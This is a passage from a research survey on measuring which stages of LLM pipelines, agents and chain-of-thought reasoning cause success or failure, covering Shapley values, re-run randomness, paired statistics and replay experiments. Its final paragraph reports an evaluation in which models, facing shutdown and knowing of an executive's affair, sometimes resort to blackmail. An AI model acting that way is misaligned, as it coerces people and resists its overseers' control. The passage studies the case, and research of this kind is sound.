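
where k is the smallest number of other parts that one has to change before this part makes a difference. On those 40 questions A has a responsibility of 1/2, because removing it matters only once B is gone. On the 40 questions where A alone is right, its responsibility is 1.

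Lyu and colleagues searched for joint effects in MetaGPT, a team of language-model agents that writes programs. They divided the agents' intermediate outputs into 12 fields, such as the problem statement and the data structures. They took problems the system had solved, replaced fields with plausible wrong versions, and looked for the smallest combinations of replacements that made the final program fail. The choice of programming language was the only field in 21.2% of the combinations that included it. In the other 78.8%, the program failed only when other fields were wrong too, so replacing one field at a time would have missed those failures.

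*SkillShapley* (2026) compares several ways of ranking the steps in an agent's written instructions. Performance fell fastest when the researchers removed the steps with the highest Shapley values. It fell more slowly when they chose steps by the effect of removing each one separately or by how well each one worked alone. A ranking based on single removals can put two steps that do the same job near the bottom, even if the agent needs one of them.

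### Two degraded stages in EviRepair

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, tested a joint loss of this kind in a system that fixes software security flaws. One group of agents diagnoses the flaw, then another writes and checks the fix. Each group includes a reviewer. The researchers degraded a stage by giving all its work to a single agent, which is milder than a knockout because the stage still produces a real output. They used the model GLM-5.2 on 230 tasks and counted a task as solved if the fix passed hidden tests.

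| System | Tasks solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups of agents | 73.04% | |
| Single agent for diagnosis | 69.13% | 3.91 points |
| Single agent for writing the fix | 67.83% | 5.21 points |
| Single agent for everything | 60.87% | 12.17 points |

The separate losses add up to 9.12 points, about 3 points less than the joint loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that the stages reinforce each other, since one reviewer can catch an error that the other misses. That would make them partial backups, like the two search stages above.

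The results for the three programming languages don't support this consistently. Converting the percentages into numbers of tasks gives the following losses.

| Language | Diagnosis degraded | Fix-writing degraded | Single agent for everything | Joint loss minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (83 tasks) | 2 | 0 | 17 | +15 |
| Python (70 tasks) | 7 | 8 | 9 | −6 |
| JavaScript (77 tasks) | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
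| All (230 tasks) | 9 | 12 | 28 | +7 |

The excess comes entirely from the Go tasks. In Python, degrading both stages did little more harm than degrading either one alone, as expected if a task needs both stages to work. An excess of seven tasks out of 230 could also be due to chance.

In the last condition, one agent did everything. This changed both stages, but it also removed the handover from diagnosis to fix-writing and put both jobs in one context. The results for this condition are identical, in every language, to those the paper reports for OpenCode, an existing coding agent, with the same model. Some of the joint loss may therefore come from merging the stages or from other differences between the systems. A cleaner test would have one agent write the diagnosis and pass it to a second agent working alone on the fix.

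### Perception and reasoning in the Gavagai study

Order can also change which stage looks like the main problem. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested whether vision-language models can learn a new concept from one image that shows it and a few that don't. The images showed synthetic animals, each with a shape, texture and pattern, and one of these attributes defined the concept. If a plain camel covered in feathers is an example and a plain pig covered in feathers is not, the concept must be the camel's shape. The model then had to classify new images by whether they showed the concept.

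The task needs perception, to read the attributes, and reasoning, to work out which one matters. Ogata and colleagues first had each model read the attributes from the images and then answer from its own readings, supplied as text. They compared this with two repairs, applied in a fixed order:

1. They replaced the model's readings with the correct attributes and called the gain the perception gap.
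2. They also told the model the defining attribute and called the further gain the reasoning gap.

The reasoning gap was larger for 12 of the 16 models. A supplementary analysis repaired perception and reasoning separately from the same starting point. To repair reasoning alone, it passed the model's readings, mistakes included, to a program that reasoned perfectly. This changed the diagnosis from reasoning to perception for three models: Gemma 4 31B and the 2B and 4B versions of InternVL3.5.

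The program scores 100% when it receives the correct attributes, and this result completes the four combinations needed to calculate an interaction. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images that show the concept and the accuracy on images that don't, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Neither fixed | Perception fixed | Reasoning fixed | Both fixed | Interaction |
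|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.9% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 100% | +7.7 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 53.7% | 69.1% | 64.7% | 100% | +19.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 71.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 100% | +10.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 68.1% | 95.9% | 71.8% | 100% | +0.4 |

For Gemma 4 31B, fixing perception alone adds 13.0 points and fixing reasoning alone adds 7.4. But fixing reasoning after perception adds 15.1, which made reasoning look like the larger problem in the first analysis. That analysis counted the entire 7.7-point interaction as part of the gain from the last repair. In the reverse order, fixing reasoning would add 7.4 points and fixing perception would add 20.7.

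The Shapley values for this model are about 17 for perception and 11 for reasoning. With only two stages, each Shapley value is the gain from repairing that stage alone plus half the interaction, so the values always rank the stages in the same order as single repairs from a common starting point. For InternVL3.5 38B, the order of repair hardly matters because the interaction is close to zero, and perception is clearly the main difficulty.

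The result also depends on how perfect reasoning should handle wrong readings. When the readings left more than one possible concept or none, the program guessed. Ogata and colleagues also ran a stricter version that counted every such case as wrong. With Gemma 4 31B's readings, this version scored 56.2%, below the 71.9% the model reached with its own reasoning. Under the strict rule, fixing perception would help more than fixing reasoning for 14 of the 16 models. A researcher who repairs a late stage has to choose some rule for faulty input. Guessing seems fairer, since a model that has to answer can also guess.

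The gains in the table are also measured from a slightly better system than the ordinary one. Gemma 4 31B scored 67.1% when it answered directly from the images, and giving it its own readings as text raised that by almost five points. On the scale from f to c, d would be 67.1%.

### The cost of testing every combination

A full factorial design runs the system with every combination of settings, so it can measure every interaction. With two settings per stage, such as deployed and repaired, k stages require 2ᵏ conditions. Adding knockout as a third setting raises this to 3ᵏ.

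| Stages | One knockout and one repair per stage | All combinations, two settings | All combinations, three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 81 |
| 6 | 13 | 64 | 729 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

The second column includes the ordinary run. Testing a four-stage pipeline on 500 items would take 4,500 runs for the single interventions and 40,500 for every combination of three settings per stage, without repeating any runs.

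In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five optional parts of an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. These parts aren't stages in a chain, and except for tool use they are mostly added instructions, but the experimental design is the same as it would be for stages. On 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered F1 from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised F1 from 0.160 to 0.254. The Shapley value of structured reasoning was +0.028, a small average benefit that doesn't show that it helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

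That change of sign may be mostly noise. Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds. Adding structured reasoning to tool use then lowered the score only from 0.233 to 0.215, a difference that was not statistically significant. Planning, tool use, reflection and structured reasoning together averaged 0.170, far below the 0.254 from the single run. A model that added up the effects of the five parts also predicted left-out combinations better than one that included interactions between pairs. With 32 combinations to search, some large interactions will appear by chance, so a full factorial experiment also needs enough repetitions to check them.

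Researchers can test fewer combinations by sampling. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools from a sample of the possible tool sets. For a pipeline, one could pick a random order, repair the stages one at a time in that order, record what each repair adds, and average over many orders. Each order needs at most k + 1 conditions. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), some properties of Shapley values can fail if a model's output changes when it receives the same input again. Storing and reusing each combination's result keeps the calculation consistent but doesn't correct any error in that result.

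An estimated Shapley value still doesn't show which stages interact. Lyu and colleagues searched for combinations directly, but 12 fields have 1,585 combinations of up to five, and they allowed at most 100 runs per problem. Their method prioritizes combinations that seem likely to change many other fields, so it can miss other combinations.

For most engineering decisions, it is enough to test a few well-chosen pairs of stages. Measuring the interaction between two stages takes four conditions, with neither stage changed, each changed alone, and both changed together. A researcher who has already run both single interventions needs to add only the last. The best pairs to test are stages that could do each other's work, because knocking out one at a time may miss a large joint loss. Consecutive stages that are both often wrong are also good choices, since repairing one at a time may miss a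 large joint gain.

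## Re-running the rest of the pipeline: randomness, hidden state and sample size

An answer that changes after a knockout or repair might have changed anyway, so a researcher needs to know how often answers change by chance.

### Why identical runs differ

The most familiar cause of randomness is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and at any temperature above zero the software picks among them at random. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token.

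Outputs still vary at temperature zero, largely because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server that returns the same results for the same batch can still give a user varying results, because the user doesn't control which other requests are in the batch.

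Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top-ranked token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at none when they ran the texts alone twice. Every change occurred where the two best tokens had almost equal scores. But a single changed token can alter everything after it. In a test on school math problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed between the two batch sizes, and special training reduced this to 38.1%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how servers can avoid the problem by always adding numbers in the same order, though this can make them slower.

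Agents also depend on tools and websites that may respond differently each time. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested agents that build websites at temperature zero. Two of its settings differed only in the feedback given after a failed attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. The first attempts' results differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). In the logs, servers started at different speeds, commands timed out in only one run, and files appeared in a different order. Feedback on one task might have affected later tasks in the same project, but results also varied in projects where the researchers had switched feedback off, falling from 50% to 0% in one of them.

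### Unchanged re-runs as a control

The basic control is to re-run the unchanged pipeline and count how many answers flip in each direction. The re-run should start where the intervention starts, with everything upstream held fixed. Otherwise it includes upstream variation that the run with the intervention doesn't have. Both kinds of run should also happen over the same period, because a provider can change a hosted model without notice. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own comparisons, some of which used runs at least a day apart.

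Some systems vary much more than others. Bu and colleagues found at most 4 changed results among 120 arithmetic problems. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of web agents three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

An average can be stable even when many individual results are not. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on the same tests. The agent's overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. A researcher could detect a change of several points in the overall score, but couldn't tell from a single pair of runs whether an intervention had made a particular task succeed.

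If a language model grades the answers, its grades can vary too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rate of agents using GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points when the researchers repeated the agents' runs, and 0.95 when they repeated only the grading. Grading the same answers twice is a way to measure variation in the grading without running the agents again.

### Shared random numbers

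Where researchers control the random number generator, they can give both runs the same random numbers. This makes the comparison more precise because

Var(repaired − original) = Var(repaired) + Var(original) − 2 Cov(repaired, original).

If the same lucky or unlucky draws affect both runs, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less.

Resuming a run partway through with its original seed, the number that starts the random sequence, may not reproduce the original continuation, because the run must also resume at the right position in the sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tool calls fail at random. They saved 24 mid-run states, restored each one with the original seed, and let a scripted program continue. Five copies of the same state always agreed with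 one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed.

The saved states didn't include the position in the random sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it too, all 24 continuations matched the original. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the error. The error never affected the final grade in this test, but the scripted program retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might respond differently.

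Exact re-runs are often impossible with hosted models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four repeated calls reproduced the earlier text. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Even with full control, fixing the seed may help less after an intervention, because a longer or shorter message can change which random draws the later steps receive.

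### Paired results

Suppose a researcher runs 500 items through a pipeline with and without a repair.

| | Repaired run right | Repaired run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original run right | 280 | 20 |
| Original run wrong | 40 | 160 |

The repair gains 40 answers and loses 20, so accuracy rises by 4 points, from 60% to 64%. With b answers gained, c lost and n items in all,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √59.2 / 500 = 1.54 percentage points.

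The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 4 ± 3 points. If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the runs as two separate groups of 500 items, the margin would be about 6 points and the interval would include zero. Pairing helps because an item that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the split between gains and losses. If the repair has no effect, each of the 60 changed items is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, has a probability of 0.013. The test does not use the 440 unchanged items.

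The test remains valid when re-runs vary. Suppose a re-run with the repair gains 40 items and loses 20, while an unchanged re-run gains 18 and loses 17. More than half of the 60 changes might then have happened without the repair, so the researcher can't say which of the 40 gains came from it. But chance gains and losses tend to cancel out, leaving a net gain of only 1 in the unchanged re-run, while the repair produced a net gain of 20.

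The total number of changes is also useful, because an intervention can change many answers without changing accuracy. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) compared two systems for diagnosing rare diseases, one with a language model and one without, on 1,122 patients. Only the system with the language model was right for 155 patients, and only the other was right for 166, so their accuracy differed by about one percentage point (95% interval −4.1 to +2.2). If an intervention changed 321 answers in this way and unchanged re-runs altered only 30, the intervention would clearly affect the answers even though its gains and losses nearly cancel.

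#### More items or more runs

Repeating every item k times in both conditions reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation in how much the repair helps different items:

variance of the average gain = (variance of the effect across items + run-to-run variance / k) / n.

In the 500-item example, the total in the brackets is about 0.118 when k = 1. If an unchanged re-run of either version flips 35 items, run-to-run variance accounts for 0.070 of that. Running each item four times would narrow the margin from ± 3.0 to about ± 2.3 points. Running 1,000 items once would narrow it to ± 2.1 with half as many runs, so adding new items is usually better than repeating runs if more items are available.

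To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain g at the usual 5% level, a study needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

items, where d is the share of items whose results change. With d at 12%, detecting a gain of 4 points takes about 580 items and detecting 2 points takes about 2,300. More items do not remove every uncertainty, however. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variation due to the choice of prompt or judge stays the same however many items a study has. An interval from one prompt and one judge can therefore be too narrow.

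#### Items that share a source

These calculations treat the items as independent, but test questions often come in groups. Gong and colleagues used 2,522 questions about only 227 videos. If a repair helps with one question about a video, it may well help with others about the same video.

A cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole videos:

1. Draw as many videos as the study has, at random, allowing repeats.
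2. Include all the questions for each video drawn, and calculate the gain.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

If each video has m questions and the effects on those questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 500 items were ten questions on each of 50 videos and ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 1.9. The margin would grow from ± 3.0 to ± 4.2 points, and the interval around the 4-point gain would include zero. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over policy reports, combines paired differences with standard errors that account for this kind of grouping, and generates every configuration's answers three times.

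#### Tests on several stages

A researcher who tests ten stages that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Holm's method limits that chance to 5%. With four stages, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

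| Stage | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| B | 0.013 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| C | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No |
| D | 0.200 | – | No |

Stage C would have passed an uncorrected test. The correction should cover every stage the researcher tested, including those left out of the final write-up.

### Replaying agents in AppWorld

An agent that sends emails or edits a database changes the environment in which its later steps run. To test a repair at step 40, a researcher must first restore the environment to its state just before that step.

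Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well this works in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 and re-ran the recorded code without calling a language model. They did this first with the declared settings, including the random seed, and then with the same settings but resetting the random number generator before every step. A run counted as a match only if it matched in two separate attempts.

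| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strictest check. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was in printed text about when a login expired. When Liu and Lu let the code continue, 24 of those 25 runs ended with the right database changes and test results, and one was too slow to finish. The other four failed runs printed the right text and got the same test results but left different data in the phone app, including different password-reset codes.

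The mismatched text did little harm here because the recorded code didn't change in response to it. In a live agent, the language model uses the text to generate the next action, so the same mismatch could change what the agent does.

Two replays can also pass every check and still differ in ways that matter later. In one run with 20 logins, the original and the replay with resets used the same login token every time, while the replay with declared settings used 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out and then tried to use the first token. The replay with resets rejected the token, but the replay with declared settings accepted it and created a playlist. So a repair that involves logging out might succeed in one replay and fail in the other.

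The checker caused a separate problem by leaving parts of the program pointing at the starting databases instead of the ones the agent had changed. If Liu and Lu had exported the database changes after grading, the number of matching runs would have fallen from 68 to 58 with resets and from 42 to 35 without. They corrected all ten affected exports from the runs with resets by keeping a direct link to the agent's databases. They found no sign that the checker had destroyed data or given a wrong grade. A researcher can avoid the problem by saving the state before grading or running the checker in a separate process.

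These results come from one agent on an old version of AppWorld. In a pilot of 12 runs from another benchmark, the replays passed every check.

### Judging a diagnosis by whether it rescues the run

Once a researcher can restore an agent's environment, a repair can test a diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 runs in which an agent failed. Another model read each failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the state before that step, checked that every earlier observation matched the record exactly, and carried out the new action. The original agent then continued by itself, five times. The score is

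causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

The second term also comes from five continuations starting at the same step. Canale and Soulis call it a placebo, though it is an unchanged re-run. It matters because restarting an agent before its mistake gives it another chance to avoid the mistake, so even a useless diagnosis could appear to work. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

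Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 models, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The lowest was 32.3 points, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after Holm's correction. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that models can diagnose many of these failures, but little evidence about which model does it best.

In one failed run, an agent handling late-delivery refunds didn't send the customer a correct email. The models proposed several repairs, including these.

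| Step | New action | Successes after new action | Successes after original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The changed refund seems to have made things worse. The other two actions both helped, though three successes against none could easily be chance. Across all the runs, the average causal repair was 41.1 points for actions that made the agent read something it had skipped and 46.5 points for actions that directly corrected a faulty operation, so an early reminder and a late correction can evidently both work.

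### More than one responsible step

Many studies of agent failures ask people to label the one step that caused the failure. A common definition is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 labeled failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those, the agent had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own possible mistake. In five, it was unclear whether the fault lay with the agent that gave an instruction or the one that carried it out. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

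DoVer splits a failed run into attempts and proposes a repair for each, such as a clearer instruction or a new plan. It then restores the state and continues from the edited step three times. These continuations succeeded 17.6% of the time on two sets of harder tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on math problems. Ma and colleagues also found that several different repairs could each fix the same failure.

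A successful repair at one step doesn't show that the failure began there or that no other change would have worked. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy could fix the run, and so could correcting the amount. If either repair is enough, neither step is solely responsible. Someone improving the agent's habits may care more about step 5, while someone designing a final check before payment needs step 40.

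When DoVer reports several repairs for the same failed run, some may be due to luck. DoVer counts a proposed cause as validated if at least two of three continuations succeed. If an unchanged re-run had a 20% chance of success, a useless edit would pass this test 10.4% of the time. With four independent useless edits to a failed run, at least one would pass in 36% of cases and at least two in 6%.

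Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that prompt the system to reconsider after it has finished, and neither rescued any of 26 failed runs. Both methods start from the end of the failed run, so they don't show how often re-running the system from the edited step would succeed without the edit. How much the edits contributed is therefore uncertain.

### Failed runs and plain retries

Studying only failed runs makes this problem worse. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. On average it fails 30, and a plain retry solves 21 of those, which looks like a 70% repair rate. But retrying the 70 successes would turn 21 of them into failures, so the system hasn't improved. A study that starts with failures can count only the gains, so chance changes don't cancel out as they do in a paired comparison of all tasks.

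Luan and colleagues compared plain retries with a targeted method on 536 failed runs by teams of web agents. The targeted method looks for a suspicious step, restores the run to that point and adds an instruction to correct the problem.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures turned into successes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry from the start | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
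| Targeted intervention | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method did almost three times as well as plain retries while using a third as many attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain most of its success. The comparison doesn't show how much of that success came from choosing the right step and how much from the added instruction. The low success rate of plain retries applies only to these tasks. In the simulated shop, 27.7% of random restarts succeeded, so each study needs to run its own retries, with the same number of attempts and the same starting points as the repair.

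A retry may succeed without fixing the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents couldn't extract the weather records. A plain retry produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that the answer was based on general historical patterns.

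## When the stages lie inside one model

Researchers can run knockouts and repairs inside a single language model, even though it has no separate parts that pass messages to each other. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can edit that text and let the model continue. A researcher can also overwrite activations, the numbers the network computes at every layer. In both cases, the researcher has to choose where one stage ends and the next begins, because no engineer has marked the boundary. A poor choice can make the result hard to interpret even if the experiment is otherwise sound.

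### Cutting, replacing and falsifying reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning, or chain of thought, before its answer, the reasoning may affect the answer as an earlier stage would, or the model might have given the same answer from the question alone. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with three kinds of knockout on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged four sentences.

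- **Cutting:** they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer at once.
- **Filler:** they replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.
- **Mistakes:** they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest again.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model then calculated 6%. That was not among the answer options, and the model chose 4.67%.

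The table's last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or edited the text.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
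| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The algebra answers depended heavily on the reasoning, while the easy science answers hardly depended on it. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it fixed only slightly more answers than it broke. Filler did not raise accuracy on any set, which suggests that the model benefited from the content of the reasoning and not just from the extra computation.

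In every row, inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning changed more answers than cutting the reasoning did. Part of that difference may be chance, because the model resampled the rest of its reasoning after each mistake.

Cutting removes information along with the reasoning process, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two mattered, according to *CRoS* (2026). Models rewarded in training for being sensitive to cuts wrote shorter, less informative reasoning that often failed to derive the answer. Those rewarded for being sensitive to mistakes explored and corrected themselves less. A large knockout effect therefore doesn't always mean the reasoning is good.

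### Copying the stated answer

Written reasoning often ends by stating the answer, and the model may simply copy it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school math problems and put errors into the first, middle or last third. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B with and without the usual closing line, "The answer is X".

| Part with errors | With the answer line (100 problems) | Without it (300 problems) |
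|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Without the answer line, errors in the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by only four points. With the line in place, that third seems to contain nearly all the important reasoning. The solution as a whole still mattered without the line, since the model got just 6% right from the question alone, but it could evidently make up for errors in any one third by using the rest.

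Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The model scored 95% with wrong reasoning and a right answer line, but only 40% with right reasoning and a wrong answer line. Larger models relied on the answer line less, and Qwen 2.5-32B still answered 94% of problems correctly when the line was wrong.

Removing even one line can introduce a new effect. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer with "Let me verify this computation", and Qwen 2.5-7B then reversed the sign of 94 of 100 answers.

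A better design removes the stated conclusion in every condition, so the model has to decide again. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this for models choosing moves in a game. The researchers also delete everything about the chosen move, then restore first the passages about the model's own next moves and then those about the opponent's replies. This is close to a rescue experiment in genetics, because it tests which of the deleted passages bring the original choice back.

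### Edits to current reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length often detect edits to their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models by interrupting correct solutions at five points, editing the reasoning, and letting each model continue eight times from the altered version. The seven edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. After a passage about slavery was inserted into its reasoning on a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote that it should refocus and returned to the problem.

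A model can rebuild lost reasoning from the problem and the earlier steps, much as the later agents in the arithmetic pipeline could rebuild what they had lost, so its recovery doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. The edits can also make the reasoning longer, which accuracy doesn't measure. A Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average. The researchers kept only problems that every model had solved, so accuracy might have fallen more on harder problems.

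Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. Lanham and colleagues had found in 2023 that paraphrasing made little difference. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that it removes expressions of doubt, such as "wait", that prompt a model to check its work. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unedited reasoning and 7.6% of those written after a paraphrase. When the researchers added "Wait" after an early paraphrase, the share of logic problems that a model solved in most of its attempts rose by 3.0 percentage points, which gives their explanation some support. However, paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning so far, while the other edits changed one step, so the amount of altered text may also matter.

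The same false step can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how a model reasons. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) inserted a sentence declaring the retrieved text completely trustworthy, even though that text conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.1% with ordinary reasoning, but from 78.1% to 28.0% with a structured method. On three Claude models, the structured method also improved accuracy, but the false sentence had little effect.

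### Supplying correct steps

In a repair, a researcher supplies steps known to be correct. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split instructors' solutions to 449 university problems into steps. Strong models could often answer a step when asked about it separately, but they failed to keep intermediate results correct through a long solution. Supplying one correct intermediate answer could raise final accuracy nearly as much as supplying a long series of sub-questions.

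Leakage is hard to avoid in this design because later intermediate answers leave less work to do. If a solution's last step is to double a number, supplying that number almost reveals the answer. Comparing repairs at several points and reporting how many steps remain after each would help.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran both a repair and a corruption on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model takes in an instruction and a camera image, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then produces ten actions before reasoning again. To corrupt a text, the researchers replaced object names, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts across ten tasks under each condition.

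| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Names the wrong object | −20.8 points |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | −85.8 points |
| Wrong | Written from the right instruction | −38.0 points |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost. In one episode with wrong reasoning, the robot picked up the cream cheese box even though the instruction was to turn on the stove. This is more informative than a failed attempt because the robot did what the edited reasoning described.

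Replacing wrong reasoning with right reasoning raised success by about 21 points when the instruction was right and 48 when it was wrong. The comparison is rough because the researchers produced the wrong reasoning differently in the two cases. Still, a correct instruction could plausibly make up for some of the harm from bad reasoning. The wrong instruction also remained in the input during the repair, which may explain why success stayed 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

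The "correct" reasoning was the model's own, written at the same moment in response to the right instruction, and nobody had checked that it was true. If the model tended to get the stove's location wrong, the repair would have copied that error.

### Resampling the model's own steps

Most of these edits insert text that the model probably wouldn't have written at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls such edits off-policy. They still show how the model responds to the inserted text. But even if an out-of-place sentence doesn't change the outcome, a similar sentence that the model wrote itself might have.

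One solution is to let the model write the alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for each sentence in a piece of reasoning:

1. Keep the text before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep the text up to and including the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
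4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Their measure is

importance = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, p(a) is an answer's frequency without the original sentence, and q(a) is its frequency with it. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. If 30% of continuations are right without the sentence and 80% are right with it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms.

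Item difficulty can't confound this comparison, because all the continuations start from the same text, and what the model writes next depends only on that text and on chance.

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard math problems, with one right and one wrong solution for each. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits and the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and after that it was much more likely to reach 19.

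Cutting the reasoning off after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the calculation. Across all the solutions, calculations looked most important when the researchers forced an immediate answer, while plans and changes of direction looked most important when they resampled. A plan largely determines which calculation follows, so it has a greater total effect even if the answer appears only after the calculation. This ranking may not hold generally, because the researchers tested only one model on ten problems.

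#### Ideas that come back

A model can also write a removed idea again later, which is a textual form of self-repair. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea reappeared and counted how many times they had to intervene. They used this method on a test in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail.

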